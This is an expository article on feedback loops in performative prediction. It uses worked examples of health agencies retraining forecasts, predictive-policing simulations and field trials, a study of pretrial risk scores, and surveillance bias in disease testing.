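| 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | Settle at 3.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 and 0.65 | 1.01 | 0.95 | Settle at 20, slowly |
| 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.21 | 1.10 | Run away |
| none | 0.8 and −0.8 | 1.13 | 0.80 | Oscillate and settle |

When c is just below the limit, the forecasts still settle, but slowly and with inflated case counts. At c = 0.65, each agency ends up with 2,000 recorded cases where ordinary testing would have found 100. An error takes about 90 rounds to shrink to 1 percent of its original size, compared with 13 rounds at c = 0.4. Agencies that retrain once a year would never see the loop settle, and their records would look like a long upward trend.

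In the last row of the table, neither agency affects itself, and the cross-effects have opposite signs. The network's forecast raises the department's count, while the department's forecast lowers the network's count, perhaps because early treatment keeps people away from its clinics. If the department's forecast starts 10 cases too high, the network's next forecast is 8 too low. The department's next forecast is then 6.4 too low, the network's is 5.1 too high, and the department's is 4.1 too high. One trip through the loop takes two rounds and multiplies the error by 0.8 × −0.8, or −0.64. This number is the *loop gain*. Because its size is below 1, the swings die down. An analyst who saw only a few weeks of these records might mistake the swings for seasonal waves.

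### Settled forecasts can still be wrong

At c = 0.4, both agencies forecast 333 cases and then record 333, although the number of infected people may be the same as when the sites recorded 100. Neither accuracy nor stability can show how many of the 333 cases come from the extra testing.

The equilibrium would still be 333 if each agency allowed for its own influence on the data. In this example the Nash equilibrium is the same as the stable one, because a forecast shifts the average of the data without making individual weeks more or less predictable. Each agency does best by forecasting that average exactly, and 333 is the only figure at which both can do this. To get back to 100, the agencies would have to forecast something else, such as infections or the number of cases that ordinary testing would find.

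### Hidden models and uneven timing

Narang and colleagues assume that every agency can see the others' models, reasoning that a population can only respond to models that are in some sense public. The health department and the hospital network never exchange models, but ordinary retraining doesn't require this when an agency's loss depends only on its own model and data. The agency can then retrain without knowing that any other exists, and the convergence result still holds. Secrecy does prevent anyone from calculating ρ, because the department can measure its own 0.3 by varying its forecasts but cannot vary the network's. Estimating the cross-effects from ordinary records is a harder statistical problem.

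The timing of retraining can determine whether errors shrink or grow. The theorem assumes that all agencies retrain together, once per round. Suppose the health department and the network each have an effect of 0.3 on themselves, with cross-effects of 0.8 and −0.8. If both retrain every week, errors shrink by about 15 percent a week. If the department instead retrains three times while the network keeps its old model, and the network then retrains three times while the department waits, errors grow by about 18 percent with each full cycle and change sign every time. The population and the two models are the same in both cases, but in the second, each agency has time to adapt fully to an outdated version of the other.

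For this pair ρ is 1.21, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the forecasts will settle. If each agency forecasts a single number, as these two do, and ρ is below 1, the forecasts settle whatever the order of retraining, provided that neither agency stops retraining for good. This is because every effect is squared in calculating ρ, which removes its sign. ρ therefore already allows for the worst case, in which all the effects push the same way, and a change of schedule can't make things worse than that.

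Agencies can also adjust their models gradually. Moving only a tenth of the way toward the latest data each round damps a balancing loop, because the agency no longer overreacts to its own correction. Gradual adjustment slows a runaway reinforcing loop but does not stop it. With c = 0.8, moving a tenth of the way cuts growth from 10 percent a round to 1 percent, which makes the problem harder to notice.

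Hardt found that a reinforcing loop can also be controlled by adding a penalty to the loss that pulls forecasts toward zero. In the linear case, a penalty of size δ divides every new forecast by 1 + δ. In the example with c = 0.8, a penalty of 0.5 stops the growth even if only the health department uses it. The department's forecast then settles at 750 cases and the network's at 1,000. But the department records 1,125 cases, so its forecast stays a third too low, and a manager who judged the model by its accuracy would probably remove the penalty.

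### Chaos among many small agencies

In a linear loop, errors die out, persist or grow in a regular pattern. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, showed that other learning rules can produce *chaos*, in which the models never settle, never repeat and are sensitive to tiny differences in where they started. In their setup, all agencies forecast the same outcome as a weighted combination of the same measurements, with weights that add up to 1. Higher forecasts lower the outcome, as when drivers avoid a road with a predicted jam. Each agency i has an influence λ_i on the outcome, and the sum of these influences, L, is the *collective influence*.

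In each round, the agencies adjust their existing weights instead of retraining from scratch. They multiply each weight by a factor that depends on the slope of the loss and on a learning rate η (eta), then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Piliouras and Yu proved that, apart from some special cases, the weights converge to the stable equilibrium if η is small enough for the given influences. They also proved that with two measurements, for any fixed η, however small, the system is chaotic when the collective influence exceeds a limit, which they call a carrying capacity.

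In the simulation, the stable weight on one measurement is 0.7. With η = 0.05 and L = 14, a weight that starts at 0.20 becomes 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47 over the first five rounds, and it shows no pattern in 100 rounds. The loss is just as erratic. The behavior remains chaotic when the agencies estimate the slope from small random samples, as real agencies would have to.

The same formula shows that, for this learning rate, weights near 0.7 stop converging to it once L passes about 8.5. If every agency had an influence of 1, eight of them could settle, but adding a ninth would make the whole group oscillate. No agency would have changed its model or methods, so each would look for an outside cause. The small steps still help, because agencies that retrained fully in this setting would stop settling once L passed 1 and would swing between the extreme weights of 0 and 1 once L passed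 about 2.3.

The result is a proof about a particular learning rule, not evidence that any group of public agencies behaves chaotically. The proof assumes that all agencies start from the same model and use the same learning rate. It also covers a single agency with overwhelming influence, so chaos doesn't require many agencies. The agencies' total influence matters in other settings too. A level of influence that is harmless when one agency has it can keep the models from settling when twenty do, and a regulator who examined the agencies one at a time would miss the problem.

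### Responses that jump

When an agency acts by threshold or favors the top-ranked district, a tiny change in a forecast can change the data completely. No finite γ describes such a response, so neither convergence theorem applies. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example in which an event is certain if the forecast is below one half, because nobody prepares, and impossible if the forecast is one half or more. An agency that forecasts 1 sees no event and retrains to 0. It then sees the event and retrains to 1, and the cycle never ends. Researchers have used urn models to study police patrols that jump in this way.

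*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasts can nevertheless be *calibrated* under any such response, even one with jumps. Calibrated means that events with a forecast of 30 percent happen 30 percent of the time. This can also hold, on average, within many groups at once, such as districts or age bands. The result applies when forecasts change outcomes but not the features used to make the forecasts.

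Unlike ordinary retraining, the method has the agency look back at its errors in similar cases before each new forecast and search for a figure at which those errors, weighted by similarity, cancel out. The agency also keeps the forecasting rule from each round and, after many rounds, picks one of them at random for every new case. The randomness is necessary. If the true chance is always one percentage point above any forecast up to 50 percent and one point below any higher forecast, no single figure is right, but a forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and a figure just above it is right on average. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many cases.

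Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be the worst available. In the example with the one-point gaps, the calibrated forecaster always forecasts roughly 50 percent and has an average squared error of about 0.25, the highest possible. A forecast of 0 would make the event happen 1 percent of the time, and a forecast of 1 would make it happen 99 percent of the time, so either would cut the error to 0.01. The two forecasts are equally accurate, but for an epidemic the choice between them would matter a great deal. An agency with that much influence is choosing an outcome, so it needs a goal other than accuracy to choose well.

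Perdomo's theorem assumes a fixed response to each forecast, and that assumption fails if a second agency keeps retraining its model. The step-by-step part of the method still works, because its guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The health department could keep its forecasts calibrated over time whatever the hospital network did. But if it stopped updating and relied on its collection of old forecasting rules, the network's next model could make them wrong.

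### Treating the other agency as outside drift

An agency that doesn't know about the others will see their influence as change from outside. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analyze data that come partly from the agency's own influence and partly from an outside source:

D_t(θ) = (1 − w_t) × D(θ) + w_t × P_t

In round t, a share w_t of the records comes from P_t, a distribution that may change over time but does not respond to the agency's model. (Lee and Zrnic write α_t for the share.) These outside records dilute the feedback, so the condition for successful retraining weakens to (1 − w) × βγ/α < 1, where w is the smallest share in any round. A model with βγ/α = 1.2 might never settle on its own, but it meets the condition if at least a quarter of its records always come from outside, because 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9.

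The stable model moves whenever P_t does, so there may no longer be a fixed model to settle on. Lee and Zrnic therefore measure the agency's total extra loss compared with using each round's stable model. For ordinary retraining, this total is at most a constant plus a multiple of the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining keeps up with slow drift but not with erratic change.

One experiment used credit records from 30,000 people, with simulated borrowers who adjust their finances to improve their scores and an outside group who don't. When the outside group changed at random every round, retraining did better if that group's share of the data shrank quickly. When the outside group stayed the same, the order reversed, and retraining did best if all the data came from that group.

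This framework suits an agency that only receives a spillover, because the other agency's influence then comes from outside. In a full loop that assumption fails, since what looks like P_t is partly a delayed response to the agency's own forecasts. In the example with c = 0.8, the health department could measure its effect on its own data as 0.3 and conclude that retraining would cope with whatever the city did. Its forecasts would then be roughly a tenth too low every week as the counts climbed. The department would attribute the climb to a steadily growing epidemic, although its own forecasts were causing part of the growth through the network.

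### Sampling error that travels between agencies

The calculations so far assume that each agency knows the exact average of its data. Real agencies work from samples, so each retraining adds a random error, which the loop carries into later rounds. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, worked out how these errors accumulate. Under essentially the same condition that ρ is below 1, and with large samples, the estimated models follow a bell curve around the path that error-free retraining would have taken. The spread in any round depends on the sampling errors of all the rounds before it. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under further technical conditions, no other well-behaved method could estimate the models on this path more precisely from the same amount of data.

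Suppose each agency in the two-agency example draws a new, independent sample every round. At c = 0.4, the standard error of each forecast is 22 percent larger than the usual formula gives, because that formula accounts for only the latest sample. At c = 0.65, it is about 2.4 times as large as the formula gives. The two agencies' errors also become correlated, with a correlation of 0.32 at c = 0.4 and 0.80 at c = 0.65, even though the agencies never share a record. Averaging the two forecasts would therefore reduce error much less than expected.

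Zhang and colleagues also give a method for estimating a Nash equilibrium. The agencies first fit a mathematical description of how the data depend on everyone's models, then calculate the equilibrium from it. This requires much more than retraining does, because someone has to observe all the models and choose a description that is at least roughly right.

A pilot study may not supply the missing information. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study agencies that train a model on a sample and then use it on a whole population, when either group may react to the forecasts. In the worst case, the sample's reactions make the forecasts come true while the population's reactions make them false, so the pilot looks like a success and the rollout fails. Their example uses German employment records from 1975 to 2017 and a model that decides which job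 seekers receive job training. The more people the agency assigns to job training, the weaker the guarantee that what it learned from the sample holds for the country.

With two agencies, a pilot can also miss the cross-effect. If the health department tries out its kits in one small district, the hospital network may not notice the extra cases or open a clinic. The pilot would then measure the 0.3 correctly but estimate c as zero.

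## When forecasts decide where police look

Police learn about some crimes, such as burglaries, from residents' reports and discover others, such as drug possession, while on patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) call these reported and discovered incidents in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Residents can report a burglary even where no officers are patrolling, but officers discover offenses only in the places they visit. A forecast that moves patrols therefore also changes where officers discover incidents, through the detection path.

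Much of the research concerns PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes. It divides a city into small boxes and gives each one a steady background rate of crime. Every recorded crime then raises the forecast for its box for a while, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. The forecast rate in a box at time t is

λ(t) = μ + sum of θω × e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)) over earlier recorded crimes

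Here μ is the background rate and tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime. θ is the expected number of further crimes each crime triggers, and ω controls how fast the effect fades. The formula uses only recorded incidents, so an increase in recording raises the forecast just as an increase in crime would.

### The Oakland simulation

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland police's drug-crime records for 2009 to 2011. They chose drug crimes because they could use a health survey to estimate drug use without relying on police data. They combined that survey, the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents resembling the real ones (Isaac, *Human in the Loop*, 2018).

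Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the police records clustered in West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. Ensign and colleagues later used the same data and reported 609 past incidents in the region with the most records and 7 in a randomly chosen region. The estimates of daily drug use incidents in the two regions were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36.

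The algorithm's forecasts followed the police records, and Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. At this stage, the forecasts reproduced the bias in the records, but the simulation had no feedback loop. Lum and Isaac then added a 20 percent chance each day that officers would discover additional crime in a targeted box. The forecasts for targeted boxes rose further above those for the rest of the city, because the algorithm used the extra discoveries as evidence of more crime in those boxes.

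Critics objected that the survey shows where drug users live, not where they commit drug crimes. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum and Isaac worked, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. The feedback result also does not depend on the drug-use estimates. Critics also questioned the choice of drug crimes, but Isaac cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco's police that the software could predict drug crimes.

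A more serious limit is that no police department acted on these forecasts. The Markup (2021) noted that the study used none of PredPol's actual predictions, and Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported that Oakland's police had turned down the software. The 20 percent figure was an assumption, so the simulation shows that the loop can occur but not how strong it would have been in Oakland.

### Why patrols can run away

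Ensign and colleagues explained the result with a much simpler model. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area matching its color. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn. The researchers assume that officers find crime at each area's true rate, which is generous to the police.

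Suppose crime is equally common in both areas and 60 percent of the balls are red. The officer spends 60 percent of days in A, so about 60 percent of the new balls are red too. The new records would match the old proportions whatever the starting split. The loop gain is exactly 1, so the patrols have no tendency to return to an even split.

Chance and the starting records therefore decide where the split settles. The long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape here depends on the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each color, every split is equally likely. With a long history, chance matters less, and the split settles close to the proportions in the starting records. Two of the Oakland regions had 609 and 379 past incidents. If crime had been equally common in both, the first would almost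 certainly have ended up with between 58 and 65 percent of the patrols, and more patrolling would not have corrected this.

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. Patrolling in proportion to crime would put the officer in B on 52.4 percent of days. But once 52.4 percent of the balls are black, 54.8 percent of the new ones will be, because the officer visits B more often and also finds more crime there per visit. The ratio of black to red among the new balls is always 1.1 times the ratio in the urn, so B's share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that, in the long run, all patrols go to B.

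This shift can be very slow, however. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each color, it will typically hold about 300,000 by the time B gets two-thirds of the patrols, which would take thousands of years at one visit a day. Patrols concentrate much faster if the system discards old records, because each new record then carries more weight. PredPol does this by training on a limited period. In a simulation with 1,000 daily rounds, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day and used the estimated drug-use rates for the two Oakland regions, 3.69 and 2.82. The patrols converged on the busier region, although its true share of the incidents was only 56.7 percent.

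The urn model gives every area with a record some chance of a visit, but a department that patrols only the top-ranked areas may never discover the offenses that would move another area up the list. Chapman and colleagues (2022) gave PredPol's algorithm randomly scattered crimes and sent simulated police to the ten top-ranked areas. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this experiment, hotspots appeared within 48 days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback.

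### When residents' reports enter the data

Most departments also record what residents report. Suppose reports and discoveries have equal weight and reports follow the true crime rates. Let x be the share of patrols in the busier Oakland region. Its reports contribute half of 3.69 whatever the patrols do, and its discoveries contribute half of 3.69 times x. The other region contributes half of 2.82, plus half of 2.82 times 1 − x. The split settles when the busier region's share of new records equals its share of patrols:

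x = 3.69(1 + x) / [3.69(1 + x) + 2.82(2 − x)]

This rearranges to 0.87x² + 5.64x − 3.69 = 0, whose only root between 0 and 1 is about 0.599. The busier region therefore gets 59.9 percent of the patrols, while its true share is 56.7 percent. Reports reduce the error from 43 percentage points to about 3. Near this balance, an extra percentage point of patrols adds about a third of a point to the region's share of new records, so the loop gain is well below 1.

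The division of patrols depends heavily on the weight of the reports. If they had a tenth of the weight instead of half, the busier region would get 78 percent of the patrols under the same equation. A forecast of burglaries, which victims often report, is therefore much less prone to this loop than a forecast of drug possession, which usually has no victim to call the police.

PredPol's own algorithm was less stable than the urn. Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of its use 300 times, retraining it every day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Its forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the true split, even with many reported incidents in the data. They came much closer when the researchers discarded some of the discovered incidents from whichever region the police were more likely to visit.

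### The Baltimore simulation

Semsar and colleagues used Baltimore's real crime records to simulate patrols in the city, where police began using predictive models around 2018. They compared PredPol's algorithm with hot spots policing, an older practice that sends officers where recent crimes were most concentrated. One hot spot map used the past month of records, and another used a longer history, starting with a year.

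Each simulation began on January 1, 2019, and lasted 300 days. The researchers varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and whether the data included residents' reports. They ran each of the eight combinations 20 times. An officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime in the same neighborhood, so two officers together had a 75 percent chance. When residents could report crimes, each crime had a 40 percent chance of being reported. The next day's forecast was based only on detected and reported crimes.

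PredPol detected the largest share of crimes, on average, in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest gap between the average shares of police in Black and white neighborhoods. Older methods are therefore not a neutral baseline. A hotspot map is built from the same records and can create the same loop.

PredPol's patrols became more unevenly distributed across neighborhoods in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the longer one. PredPol detected the most crime in half of the settings on the first day, but by the last day the longer map detected the most in six of the eight. A short trial could therefore favor a system that would detect less crime later.

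The direction of the bias depended on which crimes PredPol was trained on. Training on aggravated assaults tended to shift patrols toward Black neighborhoods, while training on all crimes shifted them toward white neighborhoods in most settings, including Mount Vernon and Canton. The Oakland result therefore does not show which group a loop will affect in another city, or even with another type of crime.

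Semsar and colleagues treated the police database as a complete record of crime, so their simulation can measure the distortion that new patrols add but not the bias already in the records, which was the main concern in Oakland. They also used the same reporting rate in every neighborhood and assumed that patrols do not deter crime.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles field trial

The Los Angeles Police Department tested PredPol's algorithm in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or from a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

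*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests in the two kinds of boxes. The North Hollywood figures are adjusted for an unequal number of days.

| Division | Arrests, analyst's boxes | Arrests, algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
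| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Arrests roughly doubled in the algorithm's boxes, but so did reported crime, which more than tripled in Foothill. Brantingham and colleagues concluded that the algorithm had found places with more crime. Total arrests in each division hardly changed, which suggests that the forecasts mostly moved arrests from one place to another. The researchers found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of the people arrested.

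This trial is the best evidence against the claim that such forecasts must produce biased arrests, but it provides little evidence about the feedback loop because the algorithm did not learn from the arrests. Officers also patrolled target boxes on the analyst's days, so the trial compared two ways of choosing boxes and cannot show how many arrests the patrols themselves caused. In Foothill's boxes, police arrested 2 Black people on the analyst's days and 9 on the algorithm's days, and a test on counts this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

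Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version that two of the three authors co-founded PredPol. That does not make the results wrong, but The Markup found few independent reviews to compare them with, because the companies had not released their raw data.

Isaac reanalyzed the arrests and reached the opposite conclusion. After dividing them by each group's population, he reported that the algorithm's effect differed significantly between ethnic groups, with the clearest increase among Black residents. This reanalysis is weak because each group's population was the same on both kinds of days, so dividing by it cannot change the ratio between them, and because the significance test requires numbers of arrests, not rates per 100,000 residents. The original data do not settle whether the algorithm's effect differed between groups.

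Patrols may also prevent crime, which would work against the detection path. If patrols deter burglars, residents report fewer burglaries and the next forecast for that box falls. The urn model leaves this effect out. With average patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 percent on the algorithm's days and 3.5 percent on the analyst's days, although the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

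### The defense that forecasts use only reported crime

Brantingham and colleagues argue that most place-based systems learn from crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery, so any self-reinforcement would send police where residents are asking for them. The urn calculation supports part of this argument, because reports sharply reduce the loop gain. But the calculation assumes that reports match true crime rates everywhere.

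Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a month, and victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other. A model that learns only from reports will forecast twice as much burglary in the first district, even if officers discover no crimes themselves. Akpinar and colleagues (2021) studied this problem by simulating crime in Bogotá from each district's rates of victimization and reporting. According to a summary by Semsar and colleagues, two forecasting models both predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes. Residents of those districts would get too little protection, the opposite of the harm in the Oakland simulation.

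Akpinar and colleagues showed a bias in the data but not a feedback loop, because they did not simulate patrols. A loop would require reporting to respond to policing, and Isaac cites two studies suggesting that it does. Levitt (1998) found that, across 26 large American cities, 10 percent more officers per resident was associated with a 1.54 percent higher reporting rate for household larceny. If the same relationship held for patrols in a neighborhood, which Levitt did not test, the loop gain would be only about 0.15. Reporting can also fall. Desmond and colleagues (2016) estimated that residents of Milwaukee's minority neighborhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. Victim surveys can help because they also count unreported crimes.

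Even data on reported crimes can reflect police procedure. Officers in Burbank, California, complained that PredPol sometimes sent them to the area around a police station after a surge in reports taken at the station.

The defense also covers only the data used in the police department's own model. An officer who patrols a box because of a burglary forecast can still find drugs in someone's pocket. Isaac found that offenses such as drug possession and loitering made up more than 41 percent of arrests in Foothill during the trial period, while property crimes made up 10.7 percent. These figures cover the whole division, not just the boxes, but they show that many arrests there were for offenses the algorithm did not forecast. Even if all those arrests were left out of PredPol's data, the courts would still receive them.

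### From a patrol to a court's risk score

In many American courts, judges receive a risk score when deciding whether to release someone before trial. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, estimates whether the person will miss a court date, be arrested again or be arrested for a violent crime. Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, list its nine inputs, which court staff enter by hand. The inputs are the person's age, whether the current offense is violent, any pending charges, three kinds of prior conviction, recent and older failures to appear in court, and any past sentence to incarceration.

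Suppose two people carry the same drugs on different blocks, and police send an officer to only one of the blocks because of a forecast. The person the officer searches may now have a pending charge and later a conviction, either of which can raise the score that the court's tool gives that person after another arrest. The other person has neither, so the tool would rate them differently for the same behavior, and nothing on the form would show that the officer was there because of a forecast.

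Patrols can also affect the data used to build such a tool. It predicts re-arrest, and a released person who lives on a heavily patrolled block is more likely to be re-arrested than someone who behaves the same way on a less patrolled one. One city's patrols would probably have little effect on the Public Safety Assessment's weights, because its developers derived them from about 1.5 million cases. Local patrols can affect each defendant's inputs much more.

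One link in this chain has been measured in San Francisco. The officer who brings an arrested person to jail chooses the booking charges, with almost no oversight. The tool had to produce its report within 24 hours, but a prosecutor typically took about 48 hours to decide which charges to file, so the score was based on the officer's charges. Some charges, such as robbery, automatically produced the strictest of four recommendations, "Release Not Recommended". Others, such as arson, raised the recommendation by one level.

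In *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, Lum, Boudin and Price (2020) examined 1,916 assessments from a pilot in 2016 and 2017. The data came from the city public defender's office, where Boudin worked. For the 88 percent of cases in which every charge had been resolved, they recalculated the tool's recommendation using only the charges that ended in conviction.

In 27.4 percent of these cases, the booking charges produced a stricter recommendation than the conviction charges would have. Booking charges triggered the automatic "Release Not Recommended" in 29.4 percent of cases, compared with 8.7 percent for conviction charges. Unproven charges triggered it for 24.5 percent of Black defendants and 18.1 percent of others. The final recommendation became stricter about equally often in both groups (27.2 and 27.5 percent), but only because more Black defendants already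 had a recommendation at or near the strictest level.

The 27.4 percent may be too high, because some well-founded charges don't end in conviction. Some guilty people are acquitted, and some plead guilty to other charges in a joint deal. The figure may also be too low, because a serious booking charge can set the starting point for a plea bargain and lead to a conviction that a milder charge would not have produced. Lum and colleagues had no data on what the judges decided.

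The study also does not connect the booking charges to a patrol forecast. Motherboard reported that San Francisco had no plans to use predictive policing. The whole chain from a forecast to a judge's decision therefore has to be pieced together from different cities:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast changes where arrests happen | Brantingham and colleagues, Los Angeles | Measured, relative to an analyst's choice of boxes |
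| Discovered offenses raise the next forecast for the same place | Lum and Isaac; Ensign and colleagues | Simulated and proved in a model |
| The extra arrests lead to charges and convictions that a score reads | The score's list of inputs | Inferred |
| Booking charges raise the score's recommendation | Lum and colleagues, San Francisco | Measured |
| The recommendation changes the judge's decision | No data in the San Francisco study | Inferred |
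| The judge's decision changes the next patrol forecast | None of these studies | Unknown |

Because the last link is unknown, the evidence supports a possible spillover from police forecasts to courts, but not a full loop. A return path from courts to police forecasts might even offset high forecasts rather than reinforce them. A person in jail cannot be arrested again on the same block, so detention could lower the block's arrest count and its next forecast.

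### Where police use these systems now

In a 2014 survey by the Police Executive Research Forum, 38 percent of American departments said they already used predictive policing, and 70 percent expected to use it within two to five years. Motherboard later reported that police in Richmond and Milpitas, California, had ended their work with PredPol.

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports that police use of AI in Britain is growing under political pressure. National guidance tells forces to check their tools for racial differences, but they rarely carry out or publish such checks. Forces also do not have to use the government's public register of algorithmic tools, which held only two police entries by 2025. A court or health service that relies on police data would therefore struggle to find out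 whether a forecast had influenced the data.

Jorgensen and colleagues asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics, working in small groups, to rate 13 uses of AI. Every group that rated hotspot forecasts called them a medium risk, acceptable only in specific settings and with rigorous checks. Every group that rated predictions about individuals, such as the risk of reoffending, called them unacceptable. The researchers also doubt that forecasts for small areas and short periods are useful, because each area has so few recorded crimes. Lasting hotspots of violence are easier to identify, and police can locate them by combining their own records with hospital and ambulance records, which depend much less on where officers patrol.

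## When forecasts decide who is tested for disease

Disease records share a weakness with arrest records: an infection enters them only if someone looks for it. The number of recorded cases is roughly

recorded cases = infections × chance of a test × chance that the test detects the infection × chance that someone reports the result

In the earlier example, the extra test kits doubled the first of these chances in the north, and recorded cases there doubled even though there were no new infections.

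This distortion is called *surveillance bias*. *Estimating the magnitude of surveillance bias in COVID-19* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2022) measured it in one region of Switzerland. Doctors there diagnosed 2,355 infections in the first wave and 20,966 in the second, which made the second look nearly nine times as large. But antibody tests on random samples of adults found that 8 percent had been infected by the end of the first wave and 19 percent by the end of the second, so the second wave was only about 1.4 times as large. An infection was therefore roughly six times as likely to be diagnosed in the second wave. The samples were small (867 people in all), but even at the extremes of both error ranges, the second wave would be less than five times as large as the first.

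In *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) call surveillance data "endogenous to policy", meaning that policy helps produce the data. In their formal model, each observation depends on the hidden state of the epidemic and on the authorities' previous action. An outside agency that downloads the counts usually can't see either the state of the epidemic or the action.

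### Two districts and 1,000 tests

A simple allocation rule can produce a large surveillance bias within weeks. Suppose a health department has 1,000 tests a week for two districts. It starts with 600 tests in the first district and 400 in the second, then divides each week's tests in proportion to the previous week's positive results, which it uses as its forecast of need. Infection levels stay constant, and every week 5 percent of tests in the first district and 6 percent in the second come back positive.

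In the starting week, the first district records 30 cases and the second 24. The second district therefore gets 24/54 of the next week's tests, or 444. The ratio of the second district's tests to the first's grows by a factor of 6/5 every week.

| Week | Tests, first district | Tests, second district | Recorded cases, first district | Recorded cases, second district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 30 | 24 |
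| 5 | 376 | 624 | 19 | 37 |
| 10 | 195 | 805 | 10 | 48 |
| 20 | 38 | 962 | 2 | 58 |

After ten weeks, recorded cases have doubled in the second district and fallen by two-thirds in the first. The urn model of police patrols drifted in the same way, but its long history slowed every change, so the drift could take thousands of years. The drift is faster here because the department uses only last week's data.

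Suppose a hospital network trains a model on the case counts. If the model extends the second district's average growth of about 7 percent a week, it will forecast 97 cases for week 20. The district could never record more than 60, even if it got all 1,000 tests.

The network's bed plan would also be wrong. If the network initially admitted one patient for every four recorded cases, it had 7.5 admissions a week from the first district and 6 from the second. By week 10, the same ratio would predict about 2 and 12, even though actual admissions hadn't changed. If the network then retrained on its admissions, the new model would estimate that 77 percent of recorded cases in the first district are hospitalized, and 12 percent in the second. A doctor who saw those figures might conclude that a dangerous variant was spreading in the first district.

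The department's rule has some merit because it finds 58 infected people in week 10, compared with 54 at the start, and the extra patients can get treatment. *Confidence in the dynamic spread of epidemics under biased sampling conditions* explains that finding patients and measuring an epidemic require different samples, and that the two aims can conflict when tests are scarce. By week 20, the measurement has largely failed in the first district, which would record only about two more cases a week if infections there doubled.

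### When the share of positive tests misleads

The network could avoid these errors by dividing positive results by the number of tests. In the second district this gives 24/400 at the start and 48/805 in week 10, about 6 percent both times. This works because the example assumes the extra tests go to the same mix of people. In practice, a clinic saves its tests for the sickest patients when it has few, and also tests people with a mild cough when it has many.

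Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2021), in *A statistical model of COVID-19 testing in populations*, give a formula for this effect. Let f be the share of the population that is infected and w the number of times more likely an infected person is to get a test than an uninfected one. (Böttcher and colleagues write w as e^b and call b the testing bias.) If the tests make no errors,

expected share positive = wf / (1 − f + wf)

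If 2 percent of the population is infected and w is about 3.1, 6 percent of tests are positive. If the extra kits reach people with milder symptoms and w falls to 2, the share drops to 3.9 percent, and the network would conclude that infections had fallen by a third. In the first district, which is losing tests, w would probably rise and increase the share. The case counts and positive shares would then suggest opposite trends in infections, both incorrect.

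Besserve, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2020), in *Assaying Large-scale Testing Models to Interpret COVID-19 Case Numbers*, estimated how quickly extra tests stop finding cases. They used several models of testing to infer infections in 66 countries and checked which inferences best predicted later deaths. Raw case counts did worst. A model in which cases were proportional to infections multiplied by tests did better, and one that allowed for diminishing returns did better still:

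recorded cases ∝ infections × T / (T + 1,710)

T is the number of daily tests per million residents. When T is far below 1,710, doubling the tests nearly doubles the number of detected cases. When T is far above 1,710, more tests detect few additional cases, and the share of tests that are positive falls.

If each district has 50,000 residents, the starting allocations amount to 1,714 and 1,143 daily tests per million. At those rates, this formula implies that the two districts have the same level of infection, and that the first has a lower positive share only because it tests more people. The department's rule then moves the allocations toward 500 tests each instead of driving them further apart. It closes a little under half of the remaining gap every week, and each district ends up recording 27 cases.

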